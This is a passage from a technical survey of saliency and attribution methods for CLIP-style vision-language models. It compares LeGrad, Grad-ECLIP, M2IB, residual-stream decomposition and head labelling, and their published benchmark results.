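The multiplication is meant to account for tokens that have picked up information from other patches. Suppose that in the first layer the wing token takes 0.4 from the head patch, and in the second the class token takes 0.5 from the wing token. The product gives the wing patch 0.5 and the head patch 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, even though the class token never attended to the head directly.

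The method requires one forward pass, one backward pass and the matrix products. It assumes that the residual connection has weight 1, however large or small the vectors are. It also drops negative gradients in every layer, so it never shows evidence against "striped wing".

Its main weakness on CLIP comes from the attention weights. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024) observe in *LeGrad* that a few background tokens attract much of the attention, consistent with *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, and that maps built on attention weights highlight these tokens too. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, attribute the method's confusing maps to the extreme sparsity of CLIP's attention. Both groups were proposing competing methods, but both sets of measurements, given below, show that this one localizes poorly on CLIP.

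### LeGrad

LeGrad leaves the attention weights out and keeps the gradient. At each layer $l$, it averages all the tokens and compares the result with the text embedding, which gives a separate score $s^l$. The map for an image with $n$ patches is

$$\bar E = \frac{1}{L}\sum_l \frac{1}{H(n+1)} \sum_h \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial s^l}{\partial A^l_{h,i,\cdot}}\right)^+$$

where $i$ runs over the tokens doing the attending. The user then drops the class token's entry and rescales the map from 0 to 1.

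Each backward step passes through only one layer, so the total computation is close to that of one forward and one backward pass. On ViT-B/16, Bousselham and colleagues' method processed 96 images per second, compared with 108 for Grad-CAM and 21 for Chefer's method.

LeGrad's layer scores are a problem for faithfulness. CLIP is trained to compare texts only with the final image embedding, so it doesn't use the similarity between a text and the tokens of layer 6. A gradient taken at layer 6 also ignores the later layers. Even in the last layer, LeGrad averages the tokens, while CLIP takes its embedding from the class token alone. LeGrad therefore explains scores that are related to the CLIP score but different from it, and the evidence linking the two comes from tests.

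Bousselham and colleagues used OpenCLIP models, which are open reproductions of CLIP, for most of these tests. ImageNet-Segmentation has 4,276 images with outlined objects. OpenImagesV7 is harder, with 36,702 images, 5,827 labels and points that people marked as on or off an object. The deletion test uses the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and averages the accuracy that remains after deletion, so a lower score is better.

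| Method | ImageNet-Segmentation overlap | OpenImagesV7 overlap | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 44.5 | 8.7 | 22.9 |
| Chefer's method | 47.5 | 5.9 | 17.7 |
| TextSpan | 40.3 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| LeGrad | 58.7 | 48.4 | 14.0 |

TextSpan is the paper's name for the gradient-free decomposition by Gandelsman and colleagues. LeGrad has five times TextSpan's overlap on OpenImagesV7 but about the same deletion score. Part of the OpenImagesV7 gap probably comes from how the test turns maps into outlines. It rescales each map from 0 to 1 and keeps everything above 0.5, so one very bright token can push the whole object below the threshold. This heavily penalizes peaked maps, even if they rank the patches well. On the deletion test, which uses only the ranking, LeGrad's advantage over Chefer's method is clear but much smaller.

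Using all layers helped most with larger models. On ViT-L/14, the deletion score improved from 20.0 with the last layer's features to 15.2 with every layer's, while on ViT-B/16 fewer layers worked better in a related test. Bousselham and colleagues also tested LeGrad on a classifier trained on FunnyBirds, a dataset of synthetic birds assembled from interchangeable parts. LeGrad scored 0.97 for target sensitivity, compared with 0.48 for Grad-CAM. This is encouraging evidence that its maps differ between targets, although the targets were species rather than parts such as wings.

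LeGrad also works on SigLIP, which replaces the class token with a final attention layer and a learned query. It takes the gradient in that layer. The maps had bright background regions that stayed the same whatever the prompt, so Bousselham and colleagues made a map for the empty prompt "a photo of" and blanked every location where that map exceeded 0.8. This gives cleaner maps, but a blanked location may have held information that the model used.

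### Grad-ECLIP

Zhao and colleagues begin from the same sum, $o = \sum_i A_i v_i$, in the last layer. They treat everything after it as linear, so each channel of $o$ has a weight equal to its gradient, $w_c = \partial s/\partial o_c$. The value of patch $i$ in the map is

$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c\, \lambda_i\, v_{ic}\Big)$$

If $\lambda_i$ were equal to $A_i$, this would be the patch's first-order contribution. Class-token weights can be applied to patches here because $o$ is an average of the value vectors and shares their channels.

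Zhao and colleagues found the real attention weights too sparse for a useful picture, so they use what they call loosened attention. They take the similarity between the class token's query $q$ and each patch's key $k_i$, the two vectors whose match determines attention, and rescale the similarities from 0 to 1 without the softmax: $\lambda_i = \Phi(q \cdot k_i)$. In the earlier example, this raises the wing's weight from a quarter of the head's to more than 60% of it, which is enough to make the wing brighter. For the final maps, they also run the last attention layer with one head instead of twelve.

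The same formula can also show which words in a caption matter to its match with the image, with the end-of-sentence token in CLIP's text encoder taking the place of the class token. Zhao and colleagues sum over the last eight layers for words but use only the last layer for images, because adding earlier layers made the image maps less faithful in their tests. LeGrad, which computes a new score at each layer, does benefit from earlier layers.

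Their main test inserts or deletes 0.5% of the pixels at a time, up to half the image, and averages CLIP's accuracy on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The summary score is the average insertion accuracy minus the average deletion accuracy. A random pixel order would give a negative score, since the deletion images keep at least half their pixels and the insertion images never have more than half. The pointing game uses 12,419 images with outlined objects.

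| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.268 | 0.342 | −0.074 | 18.5% |
| Chefer's method | 0.361 | 0.336 | 0.025 | 47.1% |
| M2IB | 0.335 | 0.363 | −0.028 | 26.4% |
| CLIPSurgery | 0.383 | 0.312 | 0.070 | 57.6% |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.384 | 0.246 | 0.137 | 89.0% |

CLIPSurgery, which compares text embeddings with patch features from a modified CLIP, matches Grad-ECLIP on insertion and covers the outlined objects better (34.7% overlap, compared with 28.7%). On the captions of MS COCO, a standard dataset of everyday photographs, Grad-ECLIP's lead is smaller but mostly holds. For word attributions, Grad-ECLIP's insertion score minus its deletion score in text retrieval was 0.077, compared with 0.022 for Chefer's method. Grad-ECLIP took 0.017 seconds per image, slightly less than Chefer's method.

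A user study is less convincing. Thirty-four people guessed which of two captions CLIP would score higher, and their accuracy rose from 67.6% to 80.0% when they saw the maps. The questions with maps always came second, so practice may explain some of the gain. The reported p-value of 0.032 also appears to be one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07.

Zhao and colleagues compared the map for a phrase with the sum of the maps for its words on 60 photographs. For adjective–noun phrases that fit the image, the average cosine similarity was 0.975. If this holds for "striped wing", its map is little more than the "striped" map added to the "wing" map, and stripes on a bird's back would brighten it too. Any method that responds almost linearly to the text embedding could behave this way, so the result doesn't show how CLIP itself combines the words.

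### Adding noise to find what the match needs

Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, ask how much of the image's information CLIP can lose before the match with the text suffers. Their method, M2IB, mixes noise into the features $f(x)$ of a chosen layer:

$$Z = \lambda \odot f(x) + \sigma(1-\lambda)\odot\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, I)$$

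Each feature has its own $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At 1 the feature passes unchanged, and at 0 only noise remains. For each image–text pair, an optimizer adjusts the $\lambda$ values to maximize

$$\mathbb E\big[\cos(e_{\text{text}},\, G(Z))\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(Z \mid x)\,\Vert\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)$$

where $G$ is the rest of the image encoder. The first term is the expected CLIP score. The second is a penalty that grows as $Z$ departs from pure noise, so it makes every retained feature costly. If noise over the sky leaves the "striped wing" score unchanged, the optimizer fills the sky with noise, and the map stays bright only where the features survive. Swapping the roles of image and text gives a map over words.

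This method and the gradient methods measure different things. If both wings in an image show the same stripes, one may be enough for the match, and the optimizer can discard the other even though CLIP used both. The size of the bright area also depends on the user's choice of $\beta$, noise level $\sigma$ and layer. The derivation assumes that the features are independent, which is rarely true of neighbouring patches.

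Each M2IB optimization step needs its own forward and backward pass. Zhao and colleagues measured 0.578 seconds per image, about 35 times as long as Grad-ECLIP. Wang, Rudner and Wilson evaluated M2IB on four image–caption datasets, including web images from Conceptual Captions and chest X-rays from MS-CXR, and report that it outperformed gradient, perturbation and attention methods. In the table above, it does worse than Chefer's method on every measure. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the datasets differ and a method with this many settings may do well only where someone has tuned them. *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (2025) is a more recent paper on the information-bottleneck approach.

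### Does Grad-ECLIP explain CLIP?

Cui and Fan (2026) argue in *Debunking Grad-ECLIP* that Grad-ECLIP is incorrect. They say reviewers kept asking them to compare their own attention-based methods with it, so they are not neutral, but most of their evidence is easy to check.

Cui and Fan's most serious criticism is that merging CLIP's twelve attention heads into one without retraining produces a different model, because CLIP learned its weights for twelve heads, each with its own attention pattern. They classified 10,000 images from ImageNet-V2, a newer test set for ImageNet classes, with both versions. Changing only the last layer of the image encoder reduced top-1 accuracy from 55.90% to 2.22%. In a smaller example with two images and their captions, the changed model gave its highest score to a mismatched pair.

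This criticism is correct, because Grad-ECLIP differentiates the changed model's score, so a map made this way is not an attribution of CLIP's own score. Zhao and colleagues' reason for preferring one head strengthens the criticism. They wrote that maps from the normal model also highlighted "surrounding context information", but if CLIP used that context, a faithful map should include it.

Cui and Fan go further and call it absurd that two models with such different performance could share an explanation, but both could depend on the same pixels. Tests by Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence that they partly do. Accuracy averaged 38% as pixels were inserted, which is impossible for a model that is right 2% of the time, so the original CLIP must have done the classifying. Maps from the changed model therefore predicted which pixels mattered to the original. A likely reason is that the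 patches' value vectors come from eleven unchanged layers.

The second criticism is that loosened attention can reverse the order of patches. Cui and Fan take a query $(1, 0)$ and keys $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(1.414, 1.414)$. The dot products are 0.8 and 1.414, so the second patch gets more attention. The cosine similarities are 0.8 and 0.707, and rescaling them gives the first patch 1 and the second 0. Their text has 8.60 instead of 1, but this error doesn't affect the argument. But the formula in the Grad-ECLIP paper uses the dot product, and rescaling dot products preserves their order. The criticism applies only to the version with cosines, which several of the same researchers describe in a later paper.

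Cui and Fan also propose Attention-ECLIP, which replaces $\sum_c w_c v_{ic}$ with the attention gradient and is otherwise the same as Grad-ECLIP. The two methods are equal by the identity at the start of this section. On 1,000 ImageNet images, accuracy after deleting the top 10% of pixels was 51.6% with Grad-ECLIP and 51.4% with Attention-ECLIP, a difference they attribute to implementation details and numerical error. Grad-ECLIP is still not equivalent to Chefer's method, which uses the actual attention weights and accumulates over layers. The description "attention-only" is also imprecise, because the attention gradient still depends on the value vectors.

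Because of this identity, the heads don't need to be merged. In a model with twelve heads, each head has its own part of $g$ and $v_i$, and the products of these parts add up to the full $g \cdot v_i$. Summing the class token's attention gradients over the heads of the unmodified CLIP therefore gives the unweighted Grad-ECLIP map. To estimate contributions, a user can multiply each head's gradient by that head's actual attention before summing. Zhao and colleagues show only example images for the multi-head version, so their scores don't measure how well it would perform.

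The same experiments give another reason to doubt loosened attention. Zhao and colleagues found that it raised insertion minus deletion from 0.118 to 0.137. In Cui and Fan's replication, the maps without it did better at all ten deletion steps and all ten insertion steps. Cui and Fan used larger steps and covered the whole image, which may explain the difference, but the benefit clearly depends on the test.

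Cui and Fan also propose a general principle that an explanation should match the model's performance. They object that the changed model gives weak scores while its maps look good. This is a weak test of faithfulness, because rescaling hides the size of the score, and a model can respond to the right pixels and still rank the captions wrongly. Their better point is that playing down the real attention weights moves the map toward what the model could have used, since the attention gradient marks where more attention would raise the score. This applies even more strongly to LeGrad, which omits those weights entirely.

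### Maps as training data for CLIP

Some uses of these maps don't require faithfulness. *Fine-Grained CLIP Fine-Tuning with Self-Annotated Region Alignment* (Zhao, Lin et al., 2026) uses them to improve CLIP's patch features, which match text poorly. The method extracts phrases such as "black car" from a caption and makes a map for each using a technique based on Grad-ECLIP. Each map provides the weights for averaging the patch features, and training moves this average closer to the phrase's embedding.

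The highest value in the unscaled map also determines how much weight each phrase gets. For a caption about beer and bananas "prepared for dinner on Tuesday", "bananas" got 0.209 and "Tuesday" got 0.017. Without this weighting, the fine-tuned model did worse than the original CLIP.

On labelled boxes from MS COCO, CLIP named the right class 41.4% of the time before fine-tuning and 62.2% after it. A separate comparison varied the source of the maps:

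| Source of the maps | Accuracy on boxes |
|---|---|
| None, fine-tuning on whole images only | 42.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 54.2% |
| MaskCLIP | 54.3% |
| Grad-ECLIP | 57.8% |

MaskCLIP makes its maps by comparing patch features directly with the text. Even Grad-CAM, which scored poorly in the earlier tests, produced about three quarters of the improvement. The training needs maps that fall roughly on the right object, regardless of what CLIP used to recognize it. A faithful map could even do harm, because if CLIP relies on water to recognize boats, a map that includes the water would train the model to match water patches with the word "boat".

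### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Target score | Cost | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer's method | The model's own score | One forward and one backward pass, then matrix products | Bright spots wherever background tokens attract attention |
| LeGrad | A separate text similarity at each layer | One forward pass and a one-layer backward step per layer | Ignores how much attention a patch received |
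| Grad-ECLIP | The CLIP score of a model with a single-head last layer | One forward pass and a short backward pass | The changed model no longer classifies images correctly |
| Attention-ECLIP | Same as Grad-ECLIP | Slightly less than Grad-ECLIP | Same as Grad-ECLIP |
| M2IB | The expected CLIP score under noise, minus a penalty for retained information | A forward and a backward pass per optimization step | Depends on the layer, noise level and penalty |

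The published results don't show whether LeGrad or Grad-ECLIP is better, because neither paper tests the other's method. Their margins over Grad-CAM aren't comparable either, because Bousselham and colleagues applied Grad-CAM at layer 8, where it worked best, while Zhao and colleagues used the output of the second-to-last layer.

Either method is a reasonable choice for locating a striped wing in a photograph, provided the wing is there. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026) argues that Grad-CAM, LeGrad and Chefer's method can all highlight an object when the prompt names a related but absent one. Gradient times real attention in the unmodified model is easier to defend for finding out what CLIP based its "striped wing" score on, although its maps are sparser and less attractive. If it highlights the head while LeGrad highlights the wing, the likely explanation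 is that the wing contains usable evidence but CLIP relied more on the head.

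## Splitting the CLIP score into contributions from patches and attention heads

A user can divide a CLIP score among patches without computing a gradient. In a vision transformer, every attention and feed-forward block adds its output to the residual stream. The final class token is therefore a sum, and a user can record its terms during an ordinary forward pass. Gandelsman and colleagues based an attribution method on this sum. The LeGrad comparison lists the method as TextSpan, which is strictly the name of a separate algorithm for labelling attention heads.

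### The decomposition

Let $[\cdot]_{\text{cls}}$ pick out the class token and let $P$ be the linear map from the class token to the image embedding $z$. With $Z^0$ as the tokens entering the first layer, and $\text{Att}^l$ and $\text{FF}^l$ as the outputs of the two blocks in layer $l$,

$$z = P[Z^0]_{\text{cls}} + \sum_l P[\text{Att}^l]_{\text{cls}} + \sum_l P[\text{FF}^l]_{\text{cls}}$$

The attention terms split further. Each head $h$ gives the class token a weighted average over all tokens, so its output is a sum with one term per token:

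$$P[\text{Att}^l]_{\text{cls}} = \sum_h \sum_i c_{i,l,h}, \qquad c_{i,l,h} = A_i^{l,h}\, P\, W^{l,h} x_i^l$$

Here $x_i^l$ is the normalized token $i$ entering the layer, $A_i^{l,h}$ is the attention weight on it, and $W^{l,h}$ combines the head's value and output matrices. Every $c_{i,l,h}$ is a vector in the space that images and texts share, so it has an inner product with any text embedding. For a text embedding $t$ of length 1, the CLIP score is

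$$\cos(z,t) = \frac{1}{\lVert z\rVert}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{l,h} c_{i,l,h}\cdot t \; + \; r \cdot t\Big)$$

The remainder $r$ contains everything that doesn't come directly from a patch token: the initial class token, the feed-forward outputs, and the class token's contribution to itself through attention.

CLIP also normalizes the class token just before the projection $P$. Gandelsman and colleagues fix the mean and standard deviation at their values from the image's forward pass, which makes this step linear for that image. They fold the scaling into $P$ and divide the constant part equally among the terms.

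Suppose a model has one layer with two heads, and the image has three patches. For "striped wing", the first head gives the wing patch an attention weight of 0.6. The vector it takes from there has an inner product of 0.2 with the text (after division by $\lVert z\rVert$), so the contribution is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The other cells work the same way:

| Patch | First head | Second head | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
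| Wing | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Beak | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Sky | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Sum | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

If the remainder contributes 0.04, the CLIP score is 0.26. The last column is the saliency map, and the bottom row gives each head's contribution. In ViT-L/14, the last four layers have 64 heads in total, so a 256-patch image has 16,384 patch-head cells for each text.

The vectors $c_{i,l,h}$ don't depend on the text, so after one forward pass, a map for another concept takes only one inner product per patch. This is convenient for a bottleneck with hundreds of concepts. Subtracting the "plain wing" map from the "striped wing" map shows which patches contribute more to one phrase's score than to the other's. Gandelsman and colleagues show examples of such difference maps.

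### How large is the remainder?

Gandelsman and colleagues measured the importance of each term by mean-ablation, which replaces the term with its average over a dataset. Replacing the direct contributions of all feed-forward blocks lowered ImageNet accuracy from 75.25% to 74.12% on ViT-L/14, and from 70.22% to 67.04% on ViT-B/16. Replacing the class token's contribution to itself lowered accuracy by about one point. Only the last four attention layers had a large direct effect on accuracy, so the direct contributions of the earlier ones could be replaced too.

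This result shows that the remainder varies little in ways that matter for classification. The remainder may still be far from zero, because mean-ablation keeps its average. A term that added 0.1 to every image's score, for example, would not change the result. The map therefore explains differences between images' scores better than it explains the absolute value of a score.

### Labelling the heads

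TextSpan looks for texts that describe what a head contributes. It starts with the head's output vectors for many images and a pool of candidate descriptions. In the main experiments, the pool was 3,498 sentences, mostly written by ChatGPT. For each description, TextSpan computes the inner product with every output vector and the variance of these products across images. It picks the description with the greatest variance, removes that description's direction from both the outputs and the remaining descriptions, and repeats. This prevents it from picking near-synonyms in every round.

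In ViT-L/14, several heads got descriptions with an obvious common theme:

| Theme | Two of the top descriptions |
|---|---|
| Colour | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph" |
| Shape | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" |
| Place | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Alberta, Canada" |
| Number | "Image with six subjects", "Image with four people" |
| Letters | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter F" |

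Projecting each head's output onto its 60 descriptions and ablating everything else reduced accuracy from the full model's 75.25% to 72.77%. The descriptions therefore span most of the information needed for classification, although this doesn't show that each label is right.

The better evidence for the labels comes from ablating heads. Images in the Waterbirds dataset show birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land, and models often misclassify a waterbird on land. Gandelsman and colleagues ablated the heads they had labelled as responding to places, then measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model classified least accurately.

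| Model | Accuracy of the unchanged model | Change with place heads ablated | Change with ten random heads ablated, best of five trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6% | +11.9 points | +6.7 points |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7% | +25.2 points | +10.0 points |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2% | +6.1 points | −0.2 points |

Random ablation alone adds ten points on ViT-L/14, so the labels account for perhaps 15 of the 25 points gained there and five or six on the other two models. The effect is still in the predicted direction on all three.

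Mapping one head's contribution to the score for one text can make the head's label more concrete. In one example, a head for places contributed to "Photo taken in Paris, France" mainly through the patches showing the Eiffel Tower. For "striped wing", a user could check whether the contribution over the wing comes from a texture head or from a head that responds to animals in general.

Many heads have no such theme. One in layer 20 had "Photo with grainy, old film effect", "Serene beach sunset" and "An image of the number 10" among its top descriptions. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, argue that this is expected because CLIP has far more concepts than heads. They studied the convolutional versions of CLIP, where only the final attention-pooling layer splits into a sum, and divided each head's output further by the neuron (channel)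 it came from. Describing each neuron–head pair with one direction caused no loss of accuracy (70.7%), whereas using one direction per neuron gave 66.9%. One pair from a butterfly neuron responded most to butterfly patterns on clothing. Even the pairs sometimes responded to unrelated things.

Other researchers have applied head labelling more widely. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) ran TextSpan on six models and found lower entanglement scores in the two large ones (0.34 and 0.36) than in the four smaller ones (0.44 to 0.54). *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) extended the decomposition to vision transformers with other kinds of attention, and *Head Pursuit* (2025) looked for specialized heads in models that generate text. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) found that ablating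 selected heads can improve CLIP on downstream tasks. The finding of letter heads seems robust, since *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) cites later work that also found them in the late layers.

### How well the maps locate objects

On ImageNet-Segmentation, Gandelsman and colleagues compared the patch maps with gradient and attention methods:

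| Method | Pixels classified correctly | Overlap with outlines | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 65.67% | 43.83% | 76.05% |
| Grad-CAM | 70.27% | 44.50% | 70.30% |
| Chefer's method | 69.21% | 47.47% | 78.29% |
| Decomposition | 75.21% | 54.50% | 81.61% |

Before scoring, they subtracted from each map the average map over all ImageNet class descriptions. Because the map is linear in the text embedding $t$, this is the same as subtracting the average class embedding from $t$. The resulting maps show what makes the image match "oriole" more than it matches a typical class, much like maps that use a softmax score over many classes as the target. Leaving out this step gives a map of the raw score for a description such as "striped wing", which will probably be less tidy.

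The subtraction may also partly explain why papers disagree about the decomposition's overlap, though a different model or threshold could be responsible too. The LeGrad comparison gives almost the same overlaps as here for Grad-CAM and Chefer's method, but only 40.3% for the decomposition, 14 points lower. Reported overlaps for both LeGrad and CHILI, a later method that reweights the heads, have since exceeded 54.50%.

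### What the sum leaves out

The sum counts only direct effects, meaning what a block adds to the class token and the projection then passes to the embedding. A block can also affect the embedding indirectly by changing what later blocks compute. The early layers and the feed-forward blocks have small direct effects, but CLIP couldn't work without them.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, measured part of this indirect influence. A neuron's second-order effect is what it adds to a token and later attention heads then carry to the class token. When they mean-ablated the second-order effects of all the neurons in layer 9 of CLIP ViT-B/32, ImageNet accuracy fell to 29.6%. Accuracy was higher, at 52.3%, when they replaced the neurons' activations themselves, which should remove more. They attribute this to self-repair, in which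 later layers compensate when an earlier one changes. So a component's direct contribution can be large even though removing it does little damage, and the reverse can also happen.

The patch map includes the feed-forward blocks' influence on patch tokens. If a neuron in layer 9 writes "stripes" into the wing token and a head in layer 11 carries it to the class token, the contribution appears in the wing's cell. The sum doesn't show why the head attended to the wing, because it takes the attention weights as given.

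It also doesn't show where a token got its information. The last four layers supply nearly all of the map, and by then the tokens have exchanged information many times. In the example above, suppose 0.05 of the wing token's 0.14 came from information an earlier layer had copied from the beak. Counting by origin would give the wing 0.09 and the beak 0.14, reversing their order. The map would still show the wing as the brightest patch and would still sum correctly. High-norm background tokens are an extreme case of the same problem.

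### Does a patch token describe its own patch?

A simpler method than the decomposition treats each patch token as if it were the final class token. It applies the last normalization and the projection $P$ to the patch token, then takes the cosine with the text embedding. If patch tokens encode their own patches in the same way that the class token encodes the image, the tokens on a bird should match "a photo of a bird" better than the tokens on the sky.

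In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) tested this on PartImageNet++, a dataset with outlined objects. For each image, they compared the average score of the object's tokens with that of the background's tokens. They call a model aligned if the object's average is higher in at least two thirds of images, and inverted if it is higher in fewer than one third.

| Model | Images where the object's tokens score higher |
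|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 classifier | 98.4% |
| DINOv2-L/14 with a classifier | 63.5% |
| DeiT-S/16 classifier | 1.4% |
| SigLIP-B/32, trained for the test | 22.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 4.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 2.0% |

Of 25 classifiers, 19 were aligned, but every CLIP-type model was inverted. In CLIP ViT-B/16, the background matched the object's name better than the object itself did in 98% of images. Larger training sets and longer training mostly strengthened the inversion. The inverted classifiers were still reasonably accurate. DeiT-S/16, for example, classified 90.6% of the images correctly.

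To find the cause, Schaffer and colleagues trained small transformers on synthetic images, each with an 8 × 8 object on a 20 × 20 background of noise. The ratio of the object's variance to the background's had the largest influence on whether a model was aligned or inverted. CLIP-type models tended to be aligned when the two variances were similar and inverted when they differed greatly. But the ratio did not fully determine the outcome. In one configuration, three random seeds gave one aligned model, one inverted model and one with no clear pattern. The models performed similarly on each task, so failed training does not explain these differences.

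They also prove that training doesn't reliably determine which pattern appears. In a toy transformer with one attention layer, they construct weights that depend on a number $\alpha$. For every $\alpha > 0$ and every $\alpha \le -1$, the model computes the optimal classifier with identical outputs, and therefore identical loss. The map is aligned on average when $\alpha > 0$ and inverted when $\alpha \le -1$.

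For example, suppose the bird's token has the value −3 in the direction of the text "bird" and the sky's token has 0. If the next attention layer multiplies these values by −1, the class token receives +3 from the bird, and the model gets the right answer. Decoding the tokens directly skips this multiplication, so it scores the bird's token below the sky's.

The head-and-patch decomposition includes this step, because the matrix $W^{l,h}$ is part of every $c_{i,l,h}$. The inversion therefore isn't evidence against the decomposition, which Schaffer and colleagues did not test. The two sets of results fit together well. Both groups studied OpenCLIP models in the same three sizes, trained on the LAION-2B dataset. Gandelsman and colleagues' maps mostly fell on the right object. When Schaffer and colleagues decoded patch tokens directly, the object's tokens won in only 2.2% to 2.9% of images in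 their longest training runs. The tokens on the object evidently hold usable information about it, but in a form that the attention heads have to translate.

The finding is a more serious problem for the version of Grad-CAM described earlier that applies the class token's gradient to patch tokens in the last layer's residual stream. This calculation is nearly the same as direct decoding, so we should expect it to highlight the background on CLIP. Schaffer and colleagues leave gradient methods to future work, but their last-layer results support this expectation: the object outscored the background in 14.3% of images for CLIP ViT-B/16.

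Schaffer and colleagues argue that high-norm tokens don't explain the inversion, because models with and without registers can show the same pattern. But their comparison used DINOv2 classifiers, so background tokens that store information about the whole image could still contribute to it in CLIP. They also tested only whole objects, so we don't know whether "striped wing" would give the same result as "bird".

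### Embedding crops of the image

One way to avoid the mixing of tokens is to show the model only one crop of the image at a time. Giulivi and Boracchi's Concept Visualization does this, scoring overlapping crops by rank. Its main advantage is that a high score for a crop can only have come from the pixels in that crop. The decomposition had already produced a map for any text seven months earlier, although Giulivi and Boracchi describe theirs as the first saliency method for any concept.

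The score relies on dictionary definitions, so Giulivi and Boracchi first checked whether the definitions work as descriptions of images. They took six pairs of ImageNet categories, such as spiders and butterflies, and used the score for one category to separate its images from those of the other. The area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.862 to 0.997. The score did best or tied for best on five of the six pairs. Taking the highest rank among a concept's subtypes helped most for hoofed animals against bears, raising the area from 0.743 to 0.956.

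Localization was tested by drawing boxes around birds in CUB, a set of photographs used in many concept bottleneck models. The box was close enough in 76.2% of images, compared with 73.2% for CAM and 78.1% for the best competitor. The competing methods all used classifiers trained on bird species. However, the concept was just "bird", and finding the only bird in a photograph is much easier than finding its striped wing.

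In a user study, 18 students saw the maps but not the photographs, and chose the right caption out of four in 76.4% of cases. They could look up a map for any of about 7,000 concepts, so a strong map for "zebra" would often have revealed the right caption. The result shows that the maps convey what CLIP recognizes in the crops, but the study didn't test whether CLIP uses the same regions when it processes the whole photograph.

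Cropping causes the failures that Giulivi and Boracchi report. The method missed a small truck and a low-contrast drink. Crops from the middle of a large aeroplane contained too little context to be recognizable. The match for "person" was often weak because a crop of a shirt matches "clothing" better.

### When a gradient map should agree

The decomposition and the gradient methods are closely related in the last layer. As shown in the section on methods designed for CLIP, gradient times attention gives patch $i$ the value $A_i\,(g \cdot v_i)$, where $v_i$ is the value vector and $g$ the gradient of the score with respect to the head's output. Let $W_O$ be the head's output matrix. The decomposition gives

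$$A_i\,\frac{t \cdot P\,W_O\,v_i}{\lVert z\rVert}$$

The two are equal if $g = (P W_O)^T t / \lVert z\rVert$. This holds when the user computes the gradient with the final normalization and the embedding's length held constant, and bypasses the last feed-forward block. That block's direct contribution seems to vary little between images, so in practice the maps should be similar if the user keeps the signs and sums over all heads.

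The decomposition and gradient times attention can give different results for heads in earlier layers. Suppose a head in the second-to-last layer adds 0.05 directly to the "striped wing" score, and the last layer responds to that head's output by subtracting 0.03. The decomposition assigns 0.05 to the head's patches. Gradient times attention assigns them 0.02 if the last layer's response is linear, because the gradient also passes through that layer. The gradient better predicts the effect of a small change, while the decomposition shows which patches supplied the terms that CLIP added up.

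Grad-CAM is less likely to match either, because it averages gradients over patches. LeGrad and Grad-ECLIP can also differ from the decomposition in any layer, because neither uses the actual attention weights.

The decomposition and gradient times attention over the last four layers both need little compute, so they can be run on the same photograph. If only the decomposition highlights the wing, later layers may have cancelled the wing's contribution. Covering the wing and measuring the CLIP score again tests this directly.

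## Mapping words in models that mix image and text tokens

CLIP finishes encoding the image before comparing it with a text, so the same set of patch contributions can be reused for every phrase. Other vision-language models let text tokens draw information from image tokens inside the network, so the information the word "wing" draws from the image can depend on the words around it. If the model also generates an answer, each new word depends on the ones before it.

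Dong and Crisan distinguish deep-fusion models from early-fusion models. Deep-fusion models have separate cross-attention layers, in which text tokens attend to image tokens. Early-fusion models such as LLaVA put image and text tokens into one sequence and apply a language model's ordinary self-attention to all of them.

### One word in a cross-attention model

BLIP, a vision-language model from 2022, uses cross-attention to judge whether a text matches an image. In each attention head $h$, the attention matrix $A^h$ has one row per text token and one column per image token. To map word $j$, Wall and colleagues average the gradient of the target score $y$ over the word's row and use the result to weight the heads:

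$$\alpha_{h,j} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^h_{ji}}, \qquad M_{ji} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_h \alpha_{h,j}\,A^h_{ji}\Big)$$

where $i$ runs over the $N$ image patches. Suppose "wing" gives the wing patch an attention weight of 0.6 in one head and 0.1 in another, and gives the head patch 0.1 and 0.7. If the two attention heads have average gradients of 2 and −1, the wing patch gets 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. The head patch gets 2 × 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0.

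The target $y$ is usually BLIP's score for how well the whole text matches the image. The map for "wing" explains the part of that score that depends on the image information the "wing" token received. In "a bird with a striped wing", that token has usually already exchanged information with "striped", so its map doesn't isolate the word "wing".

In a cross-attention layer, only the attention matrix and the normalized image tokens that enter the layer have an entry for each image patch. Each head's output has one vector per text token because attention has already summed over the patches, so reshaping it cannot recover the patch grid. The image tokens keep the grid, but all the words share them, so a map for a single input word has to come from the attention matrix.

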